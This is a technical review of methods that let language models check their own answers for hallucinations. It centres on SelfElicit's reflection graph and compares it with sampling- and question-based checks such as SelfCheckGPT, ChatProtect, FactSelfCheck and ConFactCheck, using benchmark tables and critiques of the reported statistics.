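The false sentence mentions Dermovate, Daivonex and psoriasis vulgaris. The graph already contained a reflection that mentioned the same three entities and said the two drugs are common prescription treatments for the disease. The program therefore asked the model to compare the sentences, and the model found a contradiction. When asked which one was more accurate, it chose the earlier, correct sentence. The false one did not remain in the graph, where it could have misled later judgments.

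But resolving the conflict does not change the statement's hallucination score. The program takes that score from the first token of the reply, before the model writes the explanation and before any comparison. The true statement about the drugs therefore keeps the score from the mistaken verdict. Because a sentence takes the highest score of its statements, this could be enough to flag the whole sentence. Judging the statement again after resolving the conflict would be an obvious addition, but it would require another call to the model.

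Under the retrieval rule, the context should have included the correct reflection, because it connects exactly the three entities in the statement. But the prompt printed in the example contains no context. Either Liu and colleagues left it out of the example, or the model judged the statement without a reflection that the program should have retrieved.

### The graph contains reflections, not the answer

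The links in the graph are sentences the model wrote while checking, and the graph does not include the statements from the answer. SelfElicit therefore resolves contradictions among the model's reflections and never directly compares two statements from the answer.

Suppose the model knows that patients should take gliclazide with food. It rejects "Patients can take gliclazide with or without food" and stores a reflection with the correct advice. When the model reaches "Patients should take gliclazide with food", the program retrieves that reflection, which gives the model a good reason to accept the statement.

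If the model instead believes the false advice, it accepts the first statement and stores a reflection saying that meals don't matter. The program retrieves this reflection for the second statement, which gives the model a reason to reject the true advice. The model flags one of the two statements in either case, but which one depends on what it believed at the start. The contradiction prompt from Hussain and colleagues can't identify which statement is false, but it would report the conflict in both cases, so it could be useful to run the two checks together.

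A false claim from the answer can still get into the graph if the model repeats it. In the Lp(a) example without context, the explanation was little more than a paraphrase of the statement. If the program stores a paraphrase like that, it later gives the model the answer's own claim as background knowledge.

With one of the Qwen models on the English medical data, Liu and colleagues report that the program compared reflections in 801 of 4,510 cases (17.8%) and had to resolve a contradiction in only 48 (1.1%). The model may rarely have contradicted itself, but the program compares only reflections that mention identical entities, so it would miss some conflicts. For example, if the model had written only that Dermovate does not treat psoriasis vulgaris, the program would not have compared this with the correct reflection, which also mentions Daivonex.

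### Judging before explaining

SelfElicit makes the model give its verdict before explaining it. One reason to do this is that the probabilities of the verdict words are more informative before the model has written out its reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a judge model that wrote its reasoning first. The reasoning had already settled the verdict, so the probabilities of the verdict words revealed little about how close the decision had been.

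Asking for the verdict first doesn't guarantee a useful score, though. The same paper describes an attempt to make the judge answer with a single letter. The letters for the other verdicts each had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or probabilities below one in ten billion. If SelfElicit used a model like that, nearly every score would be almost exactly 0 or 1, and the scores wouldn't show which verdicts were uncertain.

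A model is also more likely to get a multi-step question wrong if it gives its verdict before reasoning. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues on prime numbers, senators and flights, GPT-4 began with Yes or No 95.7% of the time and then justified that answer. Telling the models to think step by step eliminated the wrong answers about senators and reduced the error rate to 10% or less for prime numbers and 30% or less for flights.

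Liu and colleagues argue that written reasoning mainly helps with calculation and logic, while in fact-checking a long chain of steps gives the model more opportunities to introduce errors. This is plausible for a statement like "gliclazide is a tablet", where the verdict depends only on whether the model has learned the fact, but less convincing for the Lp(a) statement, which the model got wrong until an earlier reflection supplied the first step. Retrieved reflections can partly replace reasoning before the verdict, but only if an earlier statement happened to bring up the right fact.

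*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which tested models as judges of other kinds of output, found that they generally did worse on easier comparisons when they had to decide without reasoning first. On harder comparisons, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly. Liu and colleagues mostly used small models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, whose judgments might worsen the most without reasoning first.

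An early verdict also affects what goes into the graph, because the model tends to write an explanation that supports the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that judges of summaries frequently wrote explanations to fit labels that the researchers had manipulated. The study covers only summarization and gives no confidence intervals, but the psoriasis example follows the same pattern, since the model answered False and then made a false claim about the drugs to justify that answer.

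Such explanations can be persuasive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible one. They also rejected fewer correct answers when given explanations, so the explanations mostly made them more willing to accept any answer and didn't clearly change how well they could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

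When Cai and colleagues instead attached an explanation from a different question in the same field, all 14 models became more likely to reject the answer, even when it was correct. This could matter for SelfElicit because, when a statement mentions gliclazide, it retrieves any stored reflection that mentions only that drug, even if the reflection is irrelevant. The comparison is not exact, since the models in that study checked answers against an image, and SelfElicit presents reflections as context rather than as arguments for the statement.

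Context can change AUROC because each statement gets different context, so some scores may move more than others. Shifting every score by the same amount would not change AUROC. But a false statement that happens to agree with an earlier reflection could end up with a lower score than a true statement that conflicts with one.

### Why the order of statements matters

The model judges the first statement with an empty graph and the last one with everything it has stored. It never returns to an earlier statement. If the Lp(a) claim had come first, the normal range would not have been available, and the model would probably have accepted the claim.

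This order may suit many answers. Biographies often open with widely known facts and contain more errors toward the end, as Min and colleagues found. The model would therefore build its graph from easy statements and use it to judge the difficult ones. But an early mistake can affect every later judgment about the same entities.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an older system, shows both effects. It asked a question-answering model thousands of yes-or-no questions about animals and plants, stored the answers, and gave the model three of them as context for each new question. The model answered that swallows have gills when it had no context, but correctly answered that they don't when given its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

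The stored answers helped overall. By the end of the test, F1 was 69.3% without context, 77.8% with three random earlier answers about the same animal or plant, and 79.5% when the program chose the earlier answers that would conflict most with a yes or a no. But an early error could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Without context, the model correctly answered that a poodle is a dog, but it denied this when the context included its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal.

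Kassner and colleagues tested something similar to a second pass over all the statements. They collected a model's answers to all the questions, then asked each question again with the relevant answers as context. F1 was 74.5%, lower than when the context came from answers that the system had gradually improved. Having every answer available did not make up for the uncorrected errors among them. The model was far weaker than current ones, so the size of these effects may not carry over to SelfElicit.

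### When a model settles its own conflicts

When two reflections contradict each other, SelfElicit labels them sentence A and sentence B and prompts the model to choose the more accurate one. The model gets no new evidence for this choice. In the psoriasis example it chose correctly, which shows that a direct comparison can bring out knowledge that the original question did not. If the model had learned the wrong fact in training, the same prompt would probably lead it to keep the wrong sentence.

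The choice can also depend on which sentence comes first. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found that a Qwen model favored later positions, and Liu and colleagues used Qwen models in many of their experiments. In the psoriasis example, the stored reflection was sentence A and the new one was sentence B, so a preference for later positions would favor new reflections, though here the model chose A. Asking twice with the order reversed would show when position affects the choice. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), models that reason at length before answering show almost none of this bias, but SelfElicit keeps these replies short to save computation.

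SelfElicit also ignores how confident the model was, so its graph treats a reflection that follows a verdict with a score of 0.51 the same as one that follows a score of 0.99. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) instead builds a graph that records a confidence for each statement and for each rule connecting statements. It then revises the model's beliefs together rather than settling one pair at a time.

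Kassner and colleagues had already shown why looking beyond a single pair of statements can help. Their model's answers included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". A constraint solver, which is a separate program, searched for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty for broken rules and changed answers. It rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with several other answers, such as "a pine is a tree". With the solver alone, F1 reached 85.8%.

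The solver could also be wrong. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked these features to cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer, so the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

The large improvement also depended on 2,612 rules about animals and plants that Kassner and colleagues supplied from existing databases. Making answers consistent does not always make them more accurate. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), checking a model's related answers with a solver raised a measure of their joint consistency by about 0.30 to 0.35, and repairing them added another 0.05 to 0.10, but the accuracy of individual answers changed only slightly. SelfElicit has no outside rules, so resolving a conflict makes its graph more accurate only when the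 model already favors the true sentence.

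## How many false statements does the iterative check find?

In tests by Liu and colleagues, SelfElicit was fairly good at ranking false sentences above true ones in medical answers, but barely better than guessing on one set of biographies. A simpler method without a graph often performed almost as well with less computation.

### Who wrote and labeled the test answers

Liu and colleagues used five test sets, but two of them contain the same medical answers, once in Chinese and once in GPT-4's English translation.

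| Test set | Author of the answers | Answers (share wrong) | Sentences (share false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Chinese and English | Chatbots on a health website | 812 (24.6%) | 5,534 (4.4%) |
| WikiBio, biographies | GPT-3 | 167 (75.4%) | 1,337 (75.9%) |
| FActScore, biographies | Chatbots of early 2023 | 323 (95.7%) | 2,477 (54.2%) |
| HaluEval 2.0, education, finance and science | ChatGPT | 551 (90.9%) | 2,464 (45.8%) |

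The models that checked the biographies and the HaluEval answers had not written them, so these tests measure how well a model can check a text from its own knowledge, but not whether it is biased toward its own writing. The results may slightly overstate how well the method works on a model's own answers, since Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge the answers of smaller models better than their own.

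For the medical answers, certified experts decided only whether each whole answer was wrong. GPT-4 then labeled the individual sentences, with the expert's verdict in front of it. Liu and colleagues checked every sentence that GPT-4 had marked false, but they describe no such review of the sentences it had marked true. If GPT-4 missed an error, a check that found it would lose points for a false alarm. The experts also marked an answer wrong if it misunderstood the user's question. SelfElicit can't detect this, because its prompt for judging a statement does not include the question. (The 10,000-item benchmark in *MedHallu* (2025) has the same name as this medical data but is unrelated to it.)

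People labeled the other sets in more detail. For WikiBio, from *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), annotators judged each sentence, and when two disagreed, the dataset uses the harsher label. Min and colleagues' FActScore labels record whether Wikipedia supports a statement, which can differ from whether it is true. The researchers searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported statements about little-known people and found support for three. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluEval 2.0, which includes only questions to which ChatGPT gave three dissimilar answers, so the answers in this set contain more errors than usual.

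### Good in medicine, close to guessing on biographies

Liu and colleagues compared SelfElicit with eight other ways of prompting the same model. The simplest is to ask whether a sentence is true, with no context. One variant adds the earlier statements from the answer, and another, called HistoryIO, also adds the model's replies about them. In three other methods, the model first reasons step by step, recalls relevant facts, or writes and answers verification questions (Chain-of-Verification). The last two compare the answer with newly generated text, either five sampled answers or a regenerated part of a triple. Every method ends with the same kind of true-or-false prompt, which supplies the hallucination score.

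The table gives the AUROC for sentences, with the best competitor other than the plain question in the last column.

| Test set and checking model | SelfElicit | Plain question | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (Chinese), Qwen1.5-7B | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.782 (HistoryIO) |
| Medical (Chinese), ChatGLM3-6B | 0.798 | 0.756 | 0.781 (HistoryIO) |
| Medical (English), Qwen1.5-7B | 0.803 | 0.762 | 0.779 (HistoryIO) |
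| Medical (English), Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.805 | 0.811 (HistoryIO) |
| Medical (English), Llama 2 7B | 0.748 | 0.697 | 0.709 (recalled facts) |
| Medical (English), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.773 | 0.724 | 0.741 (earlier statements) |
| Medical (English), GPT-4o mini | 0.682 | 0.560 | 0.703 (Chain-of-Verification) |
| HaluEval 2.0, Qwen1.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.729 | 0.780 (HistoryIO) |
| HaluEval 2.0, Llama 2 7B | 0.581 | 0.513 | 0.601 (sampled answers) |
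| WikiBio, Qwen1.5-7B | 0.594 | 0.527 | 0.587 (earlier statements) |
| WikiBio, Llama 2 7B | 0.578 | 0.516 | 0.572 (sampled answers) |
| FActScore, Qwen1.5-7B | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.510 (step by step) |
| FActScore, Llama 2 7B | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.536 (sampled answers) |

SelfElicit beats the plain question in every row and has the highest score in 10 of 13. But some of the leads are small, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. The medical set has about 240 false sentences, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.017, and the lead of 0.820 over 0.811 could be due to chance.

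The choice of model matters at least as much as the method. Asking Qwen2.5 a plain question worked slightly better on the English medical answers (AUROC 0.805) than the whole SelfElicit procedure with the older Qwen1.5 (0.803). All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and five of them are small. When Li and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all the statements from a ChatGPT answer at once, without outside evidence, its verdicts matched the human labels for 91.5% to 94.7% of the statements, depending on the subject. Agreement rates and AUROCs are different measures, but agreement this high suggests that a stronger model can do much better on such answers.

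On the FActScore biographies, no method scored above 0.54 for sentences. Min and colleagues deliberately included obscure people, and a small model has probably learned little about them. The WikiBio set avoids very obscure subjects, and SelfElicit does somewhat better there. Self-checks also seem to work less well on long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters achieved AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89 when checking their own short trivia answers, but did far worse on long texts.

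For whole FActScore biographies, the AUROC is almost meaningless. Only about 14 of the 323 biographies are free of errors, so the AUROC has a standard error of around 0.08. SelfElicit's 0.557 with Qwen1.5 therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, which would score 0.5.

The HaluEval results vary by subject. With Qwen1.5, SelfElicit improved on the plain question by 0.082 in education but by only 0.002 in finance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sentences in these answers are less related to each other, so context adds less.

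The comparison may be unfair to the method that uses sampled answers. *SelfCheckGPT* introduced the method to check a text against further answers from the model that wrote it, which for WikiBio was GPT-3. It also reports that less capable models such as LLaMA could not judge consistency well when prompted to do so. Qwen1.5 and Llama 2 are small models checking text they did not write, so the low scores here don't show how well the method works under its intended conditions.

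GPT-4o mini is the exception among the medical results, because Chain-of-Verification has a higher AUROC but SelfElicit has a higher F1 (0.329 against 0.277). This could happen if nearly all of GPT-4o mini's scores were close to 0 or 1. Suppose a check gave a score of 1 to 41% of the false sentences and 5% of the true ones, and 0 to the rest. Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.41 − 0.05) ÷ 2, or 0.68, and its F1 on these data would be 0.33, both very close to SelfElicit's results.

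### A check that flags everything

If a check flags every item, its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of items that are false. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

For the medical answers, p is 0.246 and the formula gives 0.395. For the medical sentences, p is about 0.044 and it gives about 0.085.

Several competitors have exactly these scores. Liu and colleagues report F1 on the medical data for seven combinations of language and model, so the eight competitors have 56 scores for whole answers and 56 for sentences. Of the whole-answer scores, 19 are exactly 0.395, including six of the eight with GPT-4o mini. Of the sentence scores, 8 are exactly 0.085.

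These scores result from the thresholds, which Liu and colleagues chose to maximize F1 on the separate set of labeled answers. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximizes expected F1, however rare the false items are. Weak scores can also lead to flagging everything. The plain question to GPT-4o mini had an AUROC of 0.559 for whole answers, so its scores were slightly informative, but its F1 was still 0.395.

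SelfElicit beat this baseline in all seven combinations, with F1 between 0.181 and 0.329 for sentences and between 0.408 and 0.494 for answers. Its lowest score for answers, with Llama 2, was only 0.013 above the baseline. Even the better scores can mean many false alarms. With Qwen1.5, F1 on English sentences was 0.242. If the check caught half of the false sentences at that threshold, its precision would be 16%, or about five false alarms for every error found.

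A self-check can also do worse than flagging every statement. Min and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model check statements from biographies without giving it any evidence. Its F1 for finding unsupported statements was 61.2% on InstructGPT's biographies and 52.2% on ChatGPT's. Flagging every statement would have given 71.4% and 58.3%.

### Which parts of SelfElicit help

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using two models on each of four test sets. They then averaged the relative improvement in AUROC over the sentence and answer scores.

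| Reduced version | Average advantage of the full method |
|---|---|
| No context at all | 6.8% |
| Earlier statements as context, instead of reflections | 6.0% |
| The whole graph as context, instead of retrieved reflections | 5.1% |
| New reflections added without comparing them with stored ones | 2.9% |

The improvements overlap, so they can't be added together, and they are often small in absolute terms. On English medical sentences with Qwen1.5, the full SelfElicit method scored 0.803, and the reduced versions scored 0.784 (without any context), 0.795, 0.797 and 0.796. The plain question scored 0.762, so SelfElicit kept about half of its advantage without context. That half may come from splitting sentences into statements, which the plain question does not do. On the Chinese version, however, SelfElicit without context scored lower than the plain question (0.743 against 0.771).

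For whole WikiBio biographies with Llama 2, context raised the AUROC from 0.559 to 0.705, a relative gain of 26%. This one result has a large effect on the averages. Without it, the average gain from context would be 5.6%.

The published scores also have some unexplained oddities. With Llama 2, the full method scores 0.581 on HaluEval sentences in the main results but 0.521 in the results for the reduced versions. With Qwen1.5, the version that uses the whole graph has exactly the same four scores on WikiBio and HaluEval as HistoryIO, although the two methods build their context differently.

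The advantage of reflections over earlier statements is consistent with the results of another test, in which GPT-4 judged whether the reflections were true. Explanations that Qwen wrote after its verdict, with earlier reflections as context, were true more often than step-by-step reasoning written before a verdict. The step-by-step reasoning was more varied but contained more false claims.

The 2.9% gain from comparing reflections is harder to explain, because contradictions were rare (48 in 4,510 cases with Qwen1.5 on the English medical data). In the same setting, the AUROC for whole answers rose from 0.629 to 0.656. Even if all 48 cases were in different answers, they would affect only 6% of the 812 answers. To produce the whole increase, the affected answers would have to move by an average of about 23 percentile points in the right direction, which is possible but seems a lot for one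 corrected reflection.

The same comparisons also remove duplicates, which may account for part of the gain. The reduced version skips these comparisons, so it keeps paraphrases of reflections already in the graph. The program made 801 comparisons in this setting, and up to 753 of them could have removed a duplicate.

Repetition might matter because a small model could treat a claim as more credible when its context repeats the claim. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) simulated social media users and found that repeating a statement significantly raised truth ratings from Gemma-3-4B, a small model, but had no significant effect on those from GPT-5-nano. Liu and colleagues did not test removing duplicates alone, so their results don't separate its effect from that of removing contradictions.

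### Serious medical errors

A clinical expert sorted the 200 wrong answers in the English medical set by severity. With Qwen2.5, SelfElicit flagged 43 of the 50 high-risk answers (86%), which had errors about things like side effects and the length of treatment. It flagged 77 of the 89 medium-risk answers (87%), which had errors about normal ranges or symptoms, and 56 of the 61 low-risk answers (92%), which had errors about things like the weight of a pill.

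SelfElicit also flagged 351 of the 612 correct answers, or 57%. A third of the 527 answers it flagged were wrong, compared with a quarter of all 812 answers. A reviewer who read only the flagged answers would skip 285, but 24 of those contain errors, seven of them high-risk.

Liu and colleagues report that all eight competitors caught fewer wrong answers and raised more false alarms than SelfElicit. These numbers don't fit their main results. Each competitor's precision is between 0.17 and 0.22, below the 0.246 expected from choosing answers at random, yet all of them have an AUROC above 0.5 for the same model and data. HistoryIO, for example, flagged 87 wrong and 415 correct answers. The highest AUROC compatible with those counts is 0.617, but the reported AUROC is 0.656. SelfElicit's counts are compatible with its main results, but its lead over the competitors in this test is doubtful.

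### Why long correct answers trigger alarms

Because an answer takes the highest score of any of its statements, false alarms become more likely as answers get longer. If each true statement has a chance a of scoring above the threshold, and these errors are independent, an answer with n true statements triggers a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 0.05 and n = 25, the chance for the whole answer is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. To keep it at 5%, the rate per statement would have to be about 0.2%.

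The same formula helps explain why SelfElicit flagged 57% of the correct medical answers. The answers have 6.8 sentences on average, so a false alarm rate of about 12% per sentence would be enough to produce that result. At that rate, a correct answer with 20 sentences would be flagged 92% of the time.

Real errors are probably not independent. Statements about the same drug share reflections, so one false reflection can cause several false alarms in the same answer while other answers have none. This would make the actual false-alarm rate for whole answers lower than the formula predicts. But SelfElicit uses the same threshold for answers of every length, so a long correct answer still has more chances to exceed it than a short one. Averaging the scores would reduce this problem, but could hide one dangerous error among many true statements.

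The maximum may be one reason why SelfElicit ranks sentences better than it ranks answers. With Qwen1.5 on the English medical data, its AUROC was 0.803 for sentences and 0.656 for answers. HistoryIO's was 0.659 for answers, so the graph gave no advantage in ranking them.

### What the check costs

After extraction, SelfElicit calls the model once per statement to produce both the verdict and the reflection. Each comparison with a stored reflection takes another call, and resolving a contradiction takes one more. A reflection with several sentences can lead to several comparisons.

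In the worst case, the model would have to compare every new reflection with every stored one. With one reflection per statement, n statements would require n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, or 300 for 25 statements, so the number of comparisons would grow roughly with the square of the answer's length. In practice, the model made far fewer comparisons. On the English medical data with Qwen1.5, they accounted for 2.8% of the tokens the model generated, and resolving contradictions accounted for 0.2%.

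| Method, same data and model | Calls to the model | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7,422 | 636,000 |
| HistoryIO | 7,422 | 489,000 |
| SelfElicit | 11,845 | 1,405,000 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 38,696 | 2,484,000 |
| Sampled answers | 131,066 | 10,828,000 |

SelfElicit takes far less computation than sampling, but it generates almost three times as many tokens as HistoryIO, which came within 0.024 of SelfElicit's AUROC for sentences. The table counts only generated text, not the retrieved reflections that the model has to read. SelfElicit would also take longer to return a result, because it has to judge statements one after another, while plain questions can run at the same time.

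Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors may accumulate as answers get longer, and that the growing cost could limit large-scale use. They do not know why writing reflections brings out knowledge that a direct question does not. Their method checks only facts, so it would pass an accurate answer that is incoherent or unsuitable for the person asking.

They also expect the knowledge a model gained in training to limit the method. In a further test with Qwen1.5 models from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, larger models generally did better, though the 4-billion model was an exception. SelfElicit had the highest average AUROC at almost every size, but the computation required rose nearly in proportion to model size.

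## Does asking the model again expose its errors?

SelfElicit has a model judge whether each statement in a finished answer is true. Sampling methods instead have the model answer the original question several more times, then check which statements recur. A fact the model has learned should appear in most of the answers, while something it made up will probably change from one answer to the next.

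### How SelfCheckGPT compares answers

*SelfCheckGPT* illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. Lionel Messi appears so often in training data that a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" gives "footballer" a high probability and chooses it almost every time. For "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated answers will differ. Anyone can ask for more answers, which is useful because companies don't always release the probabilities that would show this difference directly.

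In the main test, GPT-3 wrote 238 biographies and then 20 more versions of each with added randomness. For every sentence in the original, ChatGPT read the 20 versions one at a time and answered whether each supported the sentence. A Yes counts as 0, a No as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's hallucination score is the average over the 20 replies. For example, if 18 of 20 new answers about gliclazide support the statement that it lowers blood glucose and the other two do not, the statement scores 0.10. If none of the 20 mentions a 1991 trial in Lyon, a statement about that trial scores 1.

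Many of these studies report AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends on how common errors are, because random guessing gets a score equal to the share of false items. In these biographies, 73% of the 1,908 sentences contain an error, so random guessing scores 0.730, compared with 0.934 for SelfCheckGPT.

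Comparisons that need less computation also worked. A small classifier that recognizes contradictions scored 0.925 when it replaced ChatGPT. Finding the word in each sentence that occurs least often across the answers scored 0.856, close to the best result from GPT-3's own token probabilities (0.875).

These scores are partly due to biographies that GPT-3 had invented entirely. When the researchers excluded those and looked only for entirely made-up sentences, the score fell to 0.532, compared with 0.297 for guessing. Using the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article instead of sampled answers raised the score to 0.653. In the easier test, this substitution had made almost no difference (0.936).

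### What a contradiction proves

Two answers can differ without either being wrong, for instance when one leaves something out. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) therefore look only for contradictions, because when two sentences genuinely contradict each other, at least one must be false.

Instead of generating the whole answer again, the tool ChatProtect extracts a triple from each sentence, removes the object, and asks the model to write a sentence that fills the gap, given the text so far. In one example, ChatGPT had written that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. The tool reduced this to "He; was born; _", and ChatGPT wrote "He was born in 1960." In a separate prompt, the tool asked ChatGPT to explain whether the two sentences conflict and finish with Yes or No. ChatGPT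 correctly answered Yes. According to Wikipedia, Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong.

The gap keeps the second sentence on the same subject without fixing its content. Asking the model to rephrase the sentence exposed fewer contradictions because it left too little room for one. Asking it to continue the text also exposed fewer, because the model could too easily change the subject.

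In descriptions of 30 subjects, this procedure produced contradictions for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. If the original sentence is the false one in half of the remaining cases, about 82% of ChatGPT's contradicted original sentences are false. The method also finds errors that a search may miss, since annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions with online text.

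ChatGPT, used as the checker, recognized contradictions with an F1 between 78.6% and 83.7%, depending on which model had written the text. This score doesn't measure how many false sentences it found, because a false sentence that the model repeats produces no contradiction. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can be consistently wrong. The method also needs a capable checker, since Vicuna-13B recognized only 25.1% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text.

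### Counting how often a fact returns

FactSelfCheck, the method of Sawczyn and colleagues, scores single facts instead of sentences. Once it has extracted triples from the answer and the sampled answers, using one shared vocabulary, the simplest version only has to count:

hallucination score = 1 − (sampled answers that contain the fact ÷ all sampled answers)

A fact that appears in 14 of 20 sampled answers gets a score of 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. The score is the same whether the other six answers contradict the fact or omit it, so a true but minor detail can look suspicious. If only three of 20 answers mention that gliclazide is a tablet, that statement gets 0.85.

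Exact matching also misses facts that an answer implies without stating them. In a second version, a model checks whether the whole graph of a sampled answer supports the fact. In the third, the model compares the fact with the sampled answer's text instead of its graph. Both of these versions average the model's replies, as SelfCheckGPT does.

To compare the method with others, Sawczyn and colleagues score each sentence by either the mean or the maximum of its facts' scores. For facts with scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.95, the mean is 0.45 and the maximum is 0.95. The maximum did better in every version on both test sets, which makes sense because one false fact is enough to make a sentence false.

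The first test set contains the GPT-3 biographies. Sawczyn and colleagues built the second, FavaMultiSamples, from 460 answers to varied questions, in which 21.7% of the sentences are false. The table gives AUC-PR for finding false sentences, with the maximum for FactSelfCheck.

| Method | Biographies | FavaMultiSamples |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, model as judge | 0.936 | 0.469 |
| SelfCheckGPT, small classifier | 0.925 | 0.326 |
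| FactSelfCheck, facts against text | 0.925 | 0.428 |
| FactSelfCheck, facts against graphs, model as judge | 0.918 | 0.406 |
| FactSelfCheck, counting | 0.885 | 0.485 |
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.217 |

Counting has the highest score on the second set, but that result is doubtful. In the same test, counting was barely better at finding the true sentences than guessing (0.802 against 0.783), while SelfCheckGPT reached 0.884. Sawczyn and colleagues also warn that a check can get a high AUC-PR by giving every sentence the same score. If a program draws straight lines between the points of the curve, such a check gets (1 + 0.217) ÷ 2, or 0.61, higher than any score in that column. Counting gives many sentences the same score, so this effect could be raising its AUC-PR.

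The advantage of scoring facts is clearer when the test also measures facts. GPT-4o labeled 5,488 facts from the biographies by comparing them with Wikipedia. FactSelfCheck reached an AUC-PR of 0.934 when it compared facts with the text of sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT, which gives a fact the average score of the sentences that contain it, reached 0.862. Both caught about 95% of the false facts, but FactSelfCheck wrongly flagged 47% of the true ones and SelfCheckGPT flagged 68%. These error rates are probably too low, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data.

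The more accurate version also needs more calls to the model. An average biography has eight sentences and about 23 facts, so comparing every fact with 20 sampled answers takes about 470 calls, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares sentences, takes 160. Counting needs no calls beyond those for extraction. These figures don't include the calls for writing the sampled answers.

### Scoring a statement by its position in a graph

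Counting how many sampled answers support a statement gives every answer equal weight. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also consider how much the answers have in common. Their graph has a point for each answer and each statement, and it links each answer to the statements it entails.

To build the graph, researchers sample five or ten answers and have a model split five of them into statements. The model merges the lists one after another, keeping a statement only if nothing already on the list entails it. It then links each answer to the statements that answer supports. The share of answers that support a statement is its number of links divided by the number of answers.

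Closeness uses the rest of the graph as well. If every point can be reached from every other, it is

closeness = number of other points ÷ sum of the shortest distances to them

where each link has a length of 1. Suppose a model gives three answers about gliclazide, A, B and C, which contain four different statements between them.

| Statement | Answers that entail it | Share | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
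| It lowers blood glucose | A, B, C | 1.00 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Patients should take it with food | A, B | 0.67 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| It is a tablet | A | 0.33 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| A 1991 trial in Lyon confirmed its safety | C | 0.33 | 6/17 = 0.35 |

The last two statements each appear once, so counting can't separate them. Closeness ranks the tablet higher because answer A shares more of its content with the other answers than answer C does. This is only indirect evidence, because the two statements would have tied if the invented trial had been in answer A instead of answer C.

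Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 subjects from biographies and 100 from PopQA, a set of more varied topics. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the statements using Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC with ten answers.

| Test set and model | Asking directly whether it is true | Share of answers | Share plus stated confidence | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 0.609 | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
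| Biographies, GPT-4 | 0.756 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.855 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 70B | 0.580 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| PopQA, GPT-3.5 | 0.614 | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.809 |
| PopQA, GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| PopQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.572 | 0.756 | 0.775 | 0.784 |

Here each model checked its own output, as in the premise, and sampling did much better than asking directly. It had no such advantage in tests by Liu and colleagues, where small models checked texts they had not written.

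Closeness improved on the simple share by 0.016 to 0.046 in all six rows. False statements tended to lie further from the other statements in the graph. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, because with ten answers the share can take only about ten values. Adding the model's stated confidence in each statement also breaks ties, and with GPT-3.5 on biographies this produced more than half of the improvement.

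The results cover all the statements the model extracted from five answers, four of which it had written with added randomness. A user normally has only one answer to check, and its false statements may be harder to find than the occasional made-up claims in a set of several answers.

### Asking about one fact at a time

Generating whole answers again is wasteful if only a few details are in doubt. ConFactCheck, which Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, introduced, turns each detail into its own question. It works as follows:

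1. A program replaces pronouns with names, splits the answer into sentences, and marks the named entities in each as key facts.
2. A small model writes a question for each key fact, with that fact as the correct answer.
3. The language model answers the question with little or no randomness.
4. GPT-4.1 mini decides whether the new answer matches the original fact. A mismatch counts as a hallucination.
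5. If the two match, a statistical test compares the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. If they are too evenly spread, the method treats the model as unsure and counts the fact as a hallucination anyway.

A sentence's score is the average of the scores of its key facts. In one example, an answer lists 1978, 1986 and 2006 as the years Argentina won the World Cup. When asked for the years, the model gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, which exposes 2006 as the error.

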